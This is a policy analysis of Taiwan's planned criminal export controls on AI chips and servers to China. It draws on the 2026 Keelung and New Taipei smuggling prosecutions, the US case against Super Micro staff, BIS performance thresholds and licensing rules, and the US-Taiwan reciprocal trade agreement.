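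Huawei's case is a warning against expecting too much from either a blacklist or a countrywide ban, because having both did not remove the need to check who a customer really was. Yee (2026) recounts in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle* that TSMC-made chips were diverted to Huawei and that the US responded in January 2025 with stricter checks for chip factories. When the diversion came to light in 2024, Huawei had been on the American blacklist for five years, and the US had controlled advanced chips for all of China since 2022.

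A country-wide control also gives officials more work. Taiwan already has a permit system, but every sale above the threshold to a Chinese buyer would need an application. The threshold has to be high enough to spare ordinary computers and low enough that buyers cannot get around it with a larger number of slower chips. Officials would have to revise it as chips improve.

They would also need a clear reason to refuse a permit. The test in the flow chart is whether a sale carries a risk of weapons proliferation. That test suits a missile part but is hard to apply to a server for a Chinese cloud company, whose customers might include a shop, a university and an army laboratory. If the ministry kept the test unchanged, it might have to approve sales that the policy is supposed to stop, or refuse them on weak evidence.

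The country-wide control would probably burden honest exporters less than its breadth suggests. They already need American permission to sell advanced Nvidia processors to China, so those that follow US law would mostly face a second application and some delay. Companies now selling without that permission have the most to lose. The country-wide control is therefore the better choice for the most powerful AI servers, with the blacklist kept for everything else.

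Taiwan could also improve the blacklist itself. In August 2026 Wang Tsai-yi, a researcher at the Taiwanese think tank Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, proposed that Taiwan review companies the US had put on its export control list before 2022. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) reports that he wanted to close gaps in Taiwan's controls without automatically adopting every US designation. A sale to a company on the American list but not on Taiwan's may break US law without breaking any Taiwanese rule.

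Huawei and SMIC were both in this position until June 2025. Copying the whole American list would be quicker than a review, but Taiwan would be enforcing decisions its own officials had not examined, some possibly based on old evidence or on American concerns that Taiwan does not share. A review would also give the ministry its own reasons for a listing if an exporter challenged a penalty. But a review would do nothing about the unlisted trader in Shenzhen, because a company set up this year cannot be on an American list from before 2022.

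## The smuggling cases in Taiwan

Taiwanese prosecutors brought two large chip smuggling cases in 2026, one in Keelung over AI servers and one in New Taipei over military-grade chips. In both cases, the reported charges include no export offence. Prosecutors relied instead on lies the defendants allegedly told to get the goods from American suppliers. American prosecutors did charge export violations in a third case, in New York, which involves the same server maker as the Keelung case.

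### The Keelung case

The case grew out of a drugs investigation, according to 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the coast guard and prosecutors in the northern port city of Keelung acted against the suspects on 20 May 2026. According to 王's *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人* (2026), a court ordered three men who ran companies to be detained, and investigators seized 50 servers and more than NT$9 million (about US$280,000).

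These were the first known detentions of alleged AI chip smugglers in Taiwan. Prosecutors suspected the men of using false export documents to resell Super Micro servers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. Bloomberg's report in the Taipei Times made public the suspected route through Japan to Hong Kong, which prosecutors had left out of their press release.

On 29 June investigators searched 12 more places, including Super Micro's Asia-Pacific headquarters in New Taipei and the offices of its distributor Albatron and of Chief Telecom, which runs data centres. They questioned four Super Micro sales staff, an Albatron manager and a Chief Telecom employee. The court detained two of the Super Micro staff and released the other two on bail, barring them from leaving Taiwan, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Taiwan detains super micro workers in China smuggling probe* (2026). The Albatron manager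 was also in detention. Albatron and Chief Telecom said they were cooperating, and Chief Telecom added that it had no right to interfere with equipment customers kept in its data centres.

On 24 August, prosecutors announced the indictment of eight people on charges of breach of trust and forgery, including a senior partner manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch whom they identified only by his surname, Chang. 王 (2026) sets out the prosecutors' account in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*.

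The servers contained Nvidia's B300 chips. Nvidia sold them only to buyers on an approved list, who could not resell them, and orders of eight or more required a visit to the installation site. Prosecutors say that in February 2025 a Taiwanese company, Flying Tiger Technology, took control of a firm in Japan to use as a stopover. It then got onto the approved list, and by July the group had a customer and an export plan.

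Flying Tiger ordered 130 servers, supposedly for Chief Telecom's data centre. The defendants allegedly knew that the site had too little power and bandwidth to run that many. Chang nevertheless emailed senior Nvidia staff to say that he had completed the checks, and asked them to approve the order. He also allegedly hid that Flying Tiger was short of money and that a Chinese company was paying. According to 三立新聞網, the group used a fictitious lease and made the site look operational.

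Super Micro delivered the servers in three stages, and 74 reached China. Prosecutors said 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong, according to *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The last route, which Bloomberg's sources had described in June, carried the fewest servers. Customs officers stopped the other 56, which the group had declared as going to Japan, according to *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026).

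Prosecutors put the illicit profit at US$21.2 million, or about NT$675 million. They allege that a Super Micro sales manager surnamed Wang hinted to a colleague named Lin that he knew where the servers had gone, and that Lin gave Wang a share of the money to keep the scheme secret.

News reports differ on whether prosecutors charged eight people or nine because of a second set of accusations. Prosecutors say that Lin and two others, Albatron's general manager and the head of another company, took about NT$39 million from Albatron. The head of the other company was not charged over the servers, so he is the ninth defendant. 三立新聞網's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (2026) reports that these three face charges under the Securities and Exchange Act, and that a different company head is still wanted.

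The prosecutors asked for the maximum sentence of five years in prison for Chang and three others. They called Chang the central figure in getting the servers released and said he had tried to avoid responsibility. They recommended leniency for the Albatron manager and the ninth defendant, who had confessed. No verdict had been reported by early December.

The investigation continued after the indictment. In September, 三立新聞網's *輝達、美超微台灣高層涉盜賣高階伺服器 中國背後主導3藏鏡人現形* (2026) named two Chinese companies as the suspected buyers and said that investigators were looking for more accomplices. They were also checking whether Chinese officials were involved, but this is so far only a line of inquiry.

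### What prosecutors have to prove

The charges in the main Keelung case are breach of trust and forgery, neither of which concerns exporting. To prove breach of trust under Taiwan's Criminal Code, prosecutors must show that the accused violated a duty to handle another person's affairs, meant to make an unlawful gain or harm that person, and caused them a loss. Forgery covers making a document in someone else's name, and a related offence covers knowingly putting false information in one's own business records. For both offences, the document must be capable of harming the public or another person.

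The first charge fits Chang because Nvidia employed him and, according to prosecutors, relied on him to check the buyer. Flying Tiger's boss owed Nvidia no such duty, but Taiwanese law allows prosecutors to charge an outsider who takes part in an employee's breach of trust. Prosecutors may find it harder to prove a loss. If Flying Tiger paid the full price, Nvidia and Super Micro made money on the sale, and prosecutors may have to argue that the sale harmed the companies in some other way, such as by exposing them to trouble with American regulators.

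Both charges also depend on Nvidia's rules, which restricted resale and required site visits, largely because American law limits where its chips can go. Without those rules, the group would have had no reason to invent a data centre installation, and Chang would have had no check to falsify.

Sixteen of the servers went directly to China. If a trader had bought the same machines from a dealer who set no conditions on resale and had truthfully declared them for Shanghai, they would have reached the same customers without anyone forging a document or betraying an employer. An export offence would cover both that trader and the Keelung defendants because it would not depend on deception.

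The change would have less effect on the length of prison sentences. According to *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), smugglers would face up to five years under the planned controls, the same maximum prosecutors are already seeking for Chang.

For a trader who has not lied, however, the current penalties are very light compared with the possible profit. The alleged profit in the Keelung case was about NT$9 million per server. Even if officials fined the trader the maximum NT$3 million for every server, the trader would keep two-thirds of the profit. A trading ban could cost an established company more, but it would do little harm to a firm set up for one deal.

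### Super Micro and the American prosecution

Super Micro disputes part of the account of 29 June. On 2 July it denied that the authorities had raided its Taiwan office, according to Focus Taiwan's *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe* (2026). Its open letter to customers of 1 July, *Taiwan Business Update* (2026), said that it was not a target of the investigation and had been giving the Taiwanese authorities information for several months. It had also given investigators access to employees' devices and systems.

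王 describes the action of 29 June as a search. The two accounts may differ mainly over the word "raid", since investigators can search an office whose owner is cooperating with them. Prosecutors later charged two Super Micro employees, but the reported charges do not name the company. After the indictment, Super Micro went further and said its cooperation had led to the arrests of the two, who were by then former employees.

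The American case came first. On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment for conspiracy to violate export controls. Supermicro (2026) identified the accused in a statement that day. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, senior vice president and board member of the company. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a sales manager in Taiwan, and is not the Nvidia manager of the same surname in the Keelung case. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor. Supermicro, which was not a defendant, put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with Sun.

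The US Justice Department alleges that the men worked with brokers who had customers in China. According to the department's account in PC Gamer, the men directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Fortune's *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest* (2026) values the servers in the alleged scheme at US$2.5 billion. This figure covers alleged American exports over a period of years and is not an estimate of how much passed through Taiwan, where one of the accused worked.

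*A Letter From CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) presented Super Micro as a victim of schemes that had deceived both the federal authorities and its own compliance staff. That could be true of the company as a whole, but Liaw was a co-founder and sat on its board when prosecutors charged him. If the allegations are correct, a member of the board responsible for supervising the compliance staff took part in the deception.

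Super Micro's internal reviews offer only limited reassurance. In 2024, after EY resigned as the company's auditor and said it could no longer rely on management, a newly appointed director, Susie Giordano, examined several matters, including export controls. Fortune reported that she found no evidence that the company had circumvented the controls. But the orders in the American case date from 2024 and 2025, so at least some of them probably came too late for her review.

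Two directors led another investigation after the March indictment. It found that no current senior officer had been involved, according to 商傳媒's *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (2026). The finding covered only current officers, and Liang had written in March that the accused no longer had any relationship with the company. Circuit Magazine reported that Super Micro dismissed some staff and that its board accepted all the recommendations for strengthening export compliance. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly urged the company to fix its controls.

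商傳媒 describes the Taiwanese investigation as independent of the American one, but the accusations are similar. In each, employees of an American supplier allegedly helped invent a customer outside China so that Nvidia servers could go to buyers in China. Prosecutors in New York could charge the export itself, while those in Keelung had to build their case around the employees' duties and the paperwork.

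### Military-grade chips in New Taipei

In the other Taiwanese case, which did not involve AI servers, prosecutors in New Taipei indicted ten people for selling restricted American chips to Hong Kong, Taiwan's Central News Agency reported on 6 October 2026. The chips came from Analog Devices and Texas Instruments and are suitable for radar receivers, electronic reconnaissance and jamming equipment. *涉冒名中科院進口軍用晶片轉賣中港 10人獲利逾3億遭起訴* (曹, 2026) describes the accusations.

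The main defendant, Chen Chien-hsiung, had worked in sales for a chip distributor, where he learned that both American companies accepted the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, Taiwan's state weapons developer, as an end user. Prosecutors say that from 2017 he and others named the institute as the end user on purchase documents and forged the seals of its departments. Once the chips were in Taiwan, the group sold them to companies in Hong Kong, some of them Chinese-controlled.

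The group also allegedly repackaged chips from the Philippines, South Korea and Singapore and labelled them as made in Taiwan to get them past customs and the International Trade Administration. Prosecutors say the defendants made more than NT$300 million (about US$9 million) and knew that Chinese research bodies would use the chips in missiles and military radar.

The charges are fraud and forgery under the Criminal Code, and money laundering under the Money Laundering Control Act. Fraud could be charged because the group allegedly deceived the suppliers into handing over the chips. The manufacturers and their distributors required buyers to state the end user and refused to deliver if that user was in China, so the false statements made the sales possible. The forged seals support the forgery charge. The laundering charge seems to rest on the claim that the defendants disguised the chips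 partly to hide the proceeds of their crimes.

曹 reports no charge under the Foreign Trade Act, although the prosecutors stressed that Taiwan strictly controls such goods. Hong Kong is not a restricted area, and the mainland is one only for chip-making equipment, so exporting the chips was not in itself a crime. Article 27 also covers people who divert imported goods to missile production, which is close to what the prosecutors described. The prosecutors may have avoided that charge because they would have needed evidence of what happened to the chips inside China, while the forged papers and seals were in Taiwan.

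Even without an export offence, the prosecutors asked for ten years in prison for Chen, twice the maximum under Article 27, and between one and eight years for the others. Taiwanese law can already punish smugglers severely if they cheat a supplier.

The plan Bloomberg described in June might not have made this case any easier, because a chip for a radar receiver does a different job from an AI chip and could fall well below the threshold. In November, 許 reported a legislative proposal for a new article in the Foreign Trade Act that would cover certain integrated circuits more generally. It would cover chips like these only if the government listed them.

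### Detected cases and the total volume

The two Taiwanese cases are good evidence of a gap in the law. In both, prosecutors believed that people had knowingly supplied China with hardware that the US restricts, but charged them over how they had obtained it.

The cases are much weaker evidence of how common smuggling is. Investigators found the Keelung servers through a drugs case, and the New Taipei scheme allegedly began about nine years before the indictment. Other groups could easily have gone unnoticed in that time, though two cases cannot show how many. Customs officers stopped 56 of the 130 Keelung servers, or about 43 per cent, but that is the share for a single order. It cannot show what share of smuggled servers Taiwan catches overall, because it leaves out orders that nobody discovered.

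The run of cases in 2026 may reflect stronger enforcement rather than more smuggling. Investigators had begun to look harder, American officials were pressing Taiwan to act, and a company under investigation in the US was handing over information.

Because of the gap in the law, a count of smuggling cases would also miss any openly declared sales to China.

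## US export controls and how Taiwan's rules would fit them

Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a US licence to send advanced AI servers to China, including from Taiwan. As officials have described it, Taiwan's plan fits the US rules well for direct sales to mainland China, but less well for sales to Hong Kong or to Chinese companies abroad. Officials have not publicly explained what Taiwan would do if the US approved a sale.

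### How the American controls began

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in stages from 7 October that year. It added two entries to the US control list, 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers and circuit assemblies that contain them. Companies needed a licence to send either to China. Officials reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning they would refuse unless they saw a strong reason not to.

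BIS said that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and using AI to monitor its population. It also saw a problem with controls aimed only at military users, because the Chinese government works to remove the barriers between civilian and military research, which makes it harder to tell what a product is for. BIS made this point about a related restriction on Americans who help Chinese chip plants, but it is also a good argument for restricting AI chip exports to all of China.

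BIS called the control "unilateral" and said it would replace the control if an international export control group adopted one. Taiwan models its controls on European and international lists, so a purely American control did not automatically pass into Taiwanese law. This helps to explain why Taiwan had no matching rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the 2022 rules a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set new technical thresholds, extended the licence requirement to more countries, and covered companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever they were. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rules. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations.

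### How BIS measures a chip

The thresholds use two measures, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) defines in the text of entry 3A090. Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles:

total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

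Performance density is that score divided by the area of the chip's processing circuits in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could get around the limit by connecting many small, efficient chips that each fell below it.

A chip designed or marketed for data centres comes under entry 3A090 if it meets any of these conditions:

- total processing performance of at least 4,800
- total processing performance of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 3.2
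- total processing performance of at least 2,400 and performance density of at least 1.6

Other chips, such as those for gaming computers, come under the entry only if they score 4,800 or more.

Of two hypothetical data-centre chips, each with an area of 800 square millimetres, the faster performs 500 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 8-bit numbers. Its score is 2 × 500 × 8 = 8,000, so it needs a licence for China whatever its area. The slower chip performs 125 trillion steps a second and scores 2 × 125 × 8 = 2,000. Its density is 2,000 ÷ 800 = 2.5, which is too low for the second condition, and its score is too low for the third, so it falls outside the entry. If it had the same performance but an area of 400 square millimetres, its density would be 5 and it would need a licence.

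A server that contains the faster chip is generally controlled too, under 4A090 or a parallel entry for other kinds of equipment, so a seller cannot avoid the control by selling a complete machine.

### Why the rules apply to servers made in Taiwan

Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims authority over some foreign-made goods because of the American technology used to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025, sets a product test and a destination test for advanced computing goods.

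A chip meets the product test if it reaches the performance thresholds and its makers used certain American software or technology, or made it in a plant that depends on such technology. An AI chip that TSMC makes with American design software therefore meets the test even if it has never been in the United States. The destination test has covered the whole world since January 2025. BIS dropped most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide destination test, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

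Whether a server under American authority needs an export licence depends on where it is going and who is buying it. A Taiwanese seller has to check both under American rules before sending a server out of Taiwan.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to stay below the published thresholds. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a licence anyway, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. By July Nvidia said that officials had assured it they would grant licences. The requirement came in a notice to one company, so an exporter who checked only the thresholds would have missed it.

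The H200 is much more powerful, well above 4,800. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the US would allow its sale to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its licensing policy the following month (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Companies still needed a licence, but officials would judge each application on its merits instead of presuming it should be refused.

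The full rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers chips that score below 21,000 and have total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Applicants must show that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers. Shipments of the product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test samples in the United States before the chips leave for China.

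The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, so the presumption of denial remains for shipments from other countries, including Taiwan. The law firm Fenwick also lists export from the United States as a condition. An H200 that TSMC made in Taiwan therefore has a reasonable chance of reaching China legally only if it goes through the United States first.

BIS made some direct sales easier while tightening the rules elsewhere. On 31 May 2026, it issued guidance confirming that the licence requirement applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

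Larger changes came in November, as Trump left to meet President Xi Jinping in China, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). 商傳媒 called the new rule a draft in December, but it had been in force since 19 November. It is an "interim final rule", which takes effect while the public can still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and told BIS to issue it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the term the US government now uses for AI.)

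The rule's main target is rented computing. BIS had held since 2009 that a company did not export anything by letting foreign customers use its computers over the internet, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese firms could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not import. Sellers now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That equals 1,500 of the faster invented chips, or about 190 servers with eight chips each. Recommendation systems used by retailers and social media companies are exempt.

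Another part of the rule directly affects TSMC and Taiwan's chip-packaging companies. Since 2025 BIS has told such companies to presume that any advanced processor they export is a controlled data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption if a designer that meets BIS's conditions vouches for the chip's performance, or if the manufacturer or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than a set number of transistors, initially 30 billion.

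The Bureau of Industry and Security removed some of these options in November for designers in places where AI chips need a licence. The presumption makes TSMC treat the chip as controlled, and whether it needs a licence then depends on the destination and the customer. 商傳媒 simplified this slightly when it reported that manufacturers would need a licence if the designer was in China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A chip from a Chinese designer could now face American controls even if its actual performance is too low to trigger them. A Taiwanese rule based on a performance threshold would not cover that chip.

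### A direct sale to Shanghai under both systems

For example, a company in Taoyuan might want to ship a server containing eight of the faster hypothetical chips directly to a cloud company in Shanghai. Under American law, the Taiwanese seller would have to apply to BIS for a license, even if neither company had an office in the United States. BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial because the server would ship from Taiwan.

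If the seller ships it anyway, American prosecutors can bring charges. They would probably struggle to put anyone on trial, since the suspects and their records are in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. BIS can also blacklist the company, which would seriously harm a manufacturer that needs Nvidia's chips.

Under the plan, the seller would have to apply to Taiwan's International Trade Administration as well as to BIS. Either agency could stop the sale by refusing. If the seller shipped without the Taiwanese permit, Taiwanese customs officers could hold the server and local prosecutors could charge the people responsible.

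Unlike American prosecutors, Taiwanese prosecutors would also not have to show that the server's makers had used American technology.

The US and Taiwanese systems match less well when the buyer or destination changes. The table assumes that Taiwan makes mainland China a restricted area for AI servers and changes nothing else. In every case, the server contains the same eight chips.

| Sale from Taiwan | Does the seller need a US licence? | Would a sale without a Taiwanese permit be a crime? |
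|---|---|---|
| To a company in Shanghai | Yes | Yes |
| To a genuine customer in Hong Kong | Yes, because the US rules count Hong Kong as part of China | No, unless the seller knows the server will go on to the mainland |
| To a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan | Yes | No, if the server stays in Japan |
| To a Singaporean company in Singapore | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | No, if the server stays in Singapore |
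| To a Japanese data centre that will rent more than 12 million units of computing power to a Chinese company | Yes, if the seller knows about the arrangement | No, if the server stays in Japan |

If Taiwan put AI servers on its general control list, the last four sales could also need a Taiwanese permit, but the penalty for ignoring the requirement would be administrative. The Hong Kong gap is the easiest to close, because the ministry could name Hong Kong as a restricted area too. The others are harder, because Article 27 punishes people for where they send goods, regardless of who owns the buyer or who uses the computer from abroad.

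Taiwan does not have to close all of these gaps. The case for prosecuting someone who smuggles servers to Shanghai is strong. A sale to an ordinary company in Singapore, however, is an offence under American law only because BIS worries about where the servers may go next. But if the ministry intends to align fully with the American rule on foreign-made goods, as Chuang's report in November suggested, it will have to do more than add an entry to its list of restricted areas.

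### If Washington approves a sale

Because of the H200 policy, Taiwan may soon have to decide how to treat a sale to China that has an American licence.

Suppose BIS licenses an American company to sell H200 chips to a cloud provider in Shanghai. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they go to the United States for testing before the American company sends them to China. The shipment leaving Taiwan has an American address, but the Taiwanese exporter may know the chips are for Shanghai.

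In the GIGAIPC case, the High Court held that an exporter can commit an offence by sending goods towards a restricted area through another place. On that reasoning, the Taiwanese exporter might need a permit for China even though the United States had approved the sale. A judge could distinguish the two cases because GIGAIPC's manager concealed the real destination, which this exporter would have no reason to do. The chips might also go into general stock in the United States, with no Chinese buyer chosen when they left Taiwan. But exporters would be unwise to rely on either argument when they could face prison. The ministry should address licensed sales explicitly in its announcement.

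BIS could allow direct shipments from Taiwan by making an exception to its presumption of denial, or Washington could do so by extending the H200 policy to other countries. An American licence would remove the American prohibition, but it would not oblige Taiwan to issue a permit. Only Taiwanese law or an agreement between the two governments could create that obligation.

Kung's public comments do not establish such a duty. According to 自由時報, he said on 12 October that Taiwan's measures for some controlled items would correspond with American ones because of its commitments in the trade agreement. "Correspond" could cover approvals as well as restrictions, but he was speaking about only some items and did not mention licensed sales.

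Taiwan could accept every American licence automatically. This would spare companies a second review and avoid a dispute with Washington. But American officials would then decide which exports to China were crimes in Taiwan, and their interests differ from Taiwan's. The American rules limit sales to China to half the American sales volume and forbid delays to American orders. These conditions protect customers in the United States but do little for Taiwan, which has more reason than any other government to worry about what the Chinese military could do with the chips.

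Taiwan could instead decide for itself and sometimes refuse exports that Washington had approved. It would keep control of its security policy, but its companies could lose those sales, and the American government would probably object. A refusal might also be hard to defend at home if the same chips could reach China from another country.

Taiwan would probably do best to require its own permit, make the American licence a required part of the application, and treat that licence as a strong reason to approve. The ministry could still refuse if it had evidence about the buyer that BIS lacked. American law generally requires BIS to keep companies' licensing information confidential, so the exporter could supply a copy of the licence, and the ministry and BIS could agree on a way to confirm that it was genuine.

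### The gain and the cost of linking the two systems

The main benefit of a Taiwanese offence is that investigators in Taiwan can reach the people and the goods, as they did in the Keelung case. American jurisdiction is broad in law, but the chance of arrest by local officers probably deters a small trader in Taiwan more than an indictment in New York would.

The drawback is that American policy changes often. Besides the changes already described, BIS published a rule in September 2025 that extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Less than six weeks later, it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). In April 2026, days before a deadline for chip designers under the 2025 manufacturing rule, BIS issued another rule on the same subject (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

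This pace is a particular problem for criminal law, because people need to know whether an act is a crime when they commit it. The judges in the GIGAIPC case let the ministry define controlled goods partly because the Foreign Trade Act gave exporters fair warning. A Taiwanese law that punished anyone who exported without whatever licence BIS currently required would be much harder to defend. The November rule took effect three days after the public could first read it, and the H20 requirement did not appear in the published thresholds.

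The performance measures in the American rules have changed more slowly. They date from 2023, and the 2026 changes mostly concerned who could get a licence, which countries needed one and how companies used the chips. Taiwan could therefore write the 4,800 threshold and the density limits into its own announcement and change them only by public notice. It would gain most of the benefit for direct sales without adopting every American revision.

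Taiwan's rules would sometimes lag behind US rules. If the US tightened a limit first, a seller could for a time break American law without committing a crime in Taiwan, as happens now. If the US relaxed a limit first, a seller could face prison in Taiwan for a shipment the US no longer restricted. The second delay would be worse for sellers, but they could avoid prosecution by applying for a Taiwanese permit, provided the ministry answered quickly.

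## The trade agreement with Washington and the stated motives

Taiwanese officials have partly attributed the planned controls to commitments in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which Taiwan and the United States signed in February 2026. Taiwan promised to align its export controls with American ones and to enforce them with criminal as well as administrative action, but it did not promise to ban AI chip sales to China. The agreement had still not taken effect in early December, so these commitments were not yet binding while Taiwan was preparing the controls.

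### Tariffs and investment

The two governments have no formal diplomatic relations, so the offices that serve as their embassies signed for them: the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). They signed in Washington on 12 February in the presence of Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, and Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's vice premier, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Oversees Signing of U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). (USTR is Greer's office.)

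Under AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, the US would generally charge a combined duty of 15 per cent on goods covered by its "reciprocal" tariffs. It would add 11 percentage points to an ordinary duty of 4 per cent, and nothing to one of 15 per cent or more. In return, Taiwan would cut or remove 99 per cent of its tariff barriers. It also plans to help its companies buy about US$85 billion of American fuel, aircraft, power equipment and other goods between 2025 and 2029, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

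A separate memorandum, signed in January 2026, covers investment. *Chairman Smith* (2026), a statement by the House Ways and Means Committee chairman welcoming the trade deal, puts direct investment in the US by Taiwanese chip and technology companies at $250 billion.

The memorandum probably matters more to the chip industry than the 15 per cent rate does. It promises Taiwan preferential treatment in any semiconductor tariffs under Section 232, an American law on imports that threaten national security. Chips and information technology products make up more than 70 per cent of Taiwan's exports to the US. The traditional industrial and farm goods that would face the 15 per cent rate make up a little over 20 per cent, according to a cabinet statement in 台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026). The statement added that the US had not yet proposed the semiconductor tariffs. USTR links the promised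 preference to Taiwan's "economic and national security alignment", which gives Taiwan a reason to satisfy Washington on export controls before it knows what the tariffs will be.

### An agreement not yet in force

The 15 per cent formula adjusts the reciprocal tariff that President Trump imposed by executive order in April 2025. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the reciprocal tariffs had no legal basis. Washington has since been replacing them under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that unreasonably burden American commerce.

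A 10 per cent tariff connected with forced labour was due to take effect on 24 July, but Cheng said this was not the final rate, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026). On 25 November USTR proposed further tariffs on 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity. It took the trade agreement into account and proposed a total of up to 15 per cent for Taiwan, according to 張's *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15% 貿易代表署列台灣｢不合理行為及政策｣* (2026). The public can comment until 5 January 2027, and hearings start on 25 January.

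Cheng said on 26 November that the government would send the agreement and the investment memorandum to the legislature after the US had completed this process and Taiwan had secured the 15 per cent rate, Newtalk新聞 reported. The agreement takes effect the day after both sides have given written notice that their internal procedures are complete. It is therefore not in force in the United States either, although USTR's fact sheet mentions no vote in Congress. The two sides will not have to sign it again, according to 三立新聞網's *美國301關稅是什麼？*.

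Even once in force, the agreement would give Taiwan limited protection. It creates no tribunal to settle disputes. If one side thinks the other has broken a promise, it can respond under its own law, normally after asking for consultations. Either side can leave on six months' notice, and the US keeps the right to add tariffs for economic or national security reasons.

### What Taiwan promised on export controls

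The agreement goes further than the export controls and investment screening Taiwan already had, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). The main commitments on exports are in Article 5.2. Those in the table all use the word "shall", but some require much more than others.

| Subject | What Taiwan must do | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|
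| US controls in general | Align with the controls the US has in force, and ensure that no one undermines them or supplies what they hold back | Alignment |
| Diversion | Issue further rules to keep advanced chips, advanced computing goods, related equipment and machine tools from reaching "covered nations" | New rules, with the details left to Taiwan |
| Foreign-made goods | Align its rules with American ones, particularly the foreign direct product rule for semiconductors | Alignment |
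| Enforcement | Set up effective ways to take administrative and criminal action against export control violations and smuggling | Criminal enforcement, with no stated sentence |
| Wider powers | Start legal reforms so that catch-all controls can cover security risks other than weapons of mass destruction, and controls can cover intangible technology | Legal reform |
| US blacklists | Cooperate and consult regularly, with a view to restricting business with companies on American export and sanctions lists | Cooperation |

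The covered nations are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as defined in an American defence procurement law.

None of these commitments requires a ban. Taiwan could copy American rules exactly and still permit some sales, because the US runs a licensing system. But the duty to align points towards a country-wide control, because the American controls on advanced chips apply to every buyer in China. A blacklist of named buyers could not match that scope. The duty to take criminal action also fits the plan to make unauthorised exports a crime. Together, these commitments come close to what Bloomberg's sources described four months after the signing.

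Taiwan has some room to argue that the agreement requires less of it. On export controls, the agreement uses the word "align", but its wording is stricter elsewhere. Taiwan must adopt "a prohibition" on imports made with forced labour, and must match certain American import restrictions with measures of "equivalent restrictive effect". The agreement also sets no performance threshold or deadline for export controls, although it gives Taiwan six months from its start to accept American cars and medical devices that meet US standards. Taiwan could plausibly claim that a control covering only the most powerful chips and servers would comply.

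The agreement appears to require Taiwan to match future American export controls as well as today's. It defines "existing" as in effect on the day the agreement enters into force. It uses that word for the multilateral export control regimes through which Taiwan must cooperate, but not for the American controls. It refers to those as "export controls in force", which most naturally means the controls in force at any given time. Taiwan's obligations are less clear if the US relaxes a control, because the same sentence is about preventing others from undermining American restrictions. No clause obliges Taiwan to permit an export that the US has licensed.

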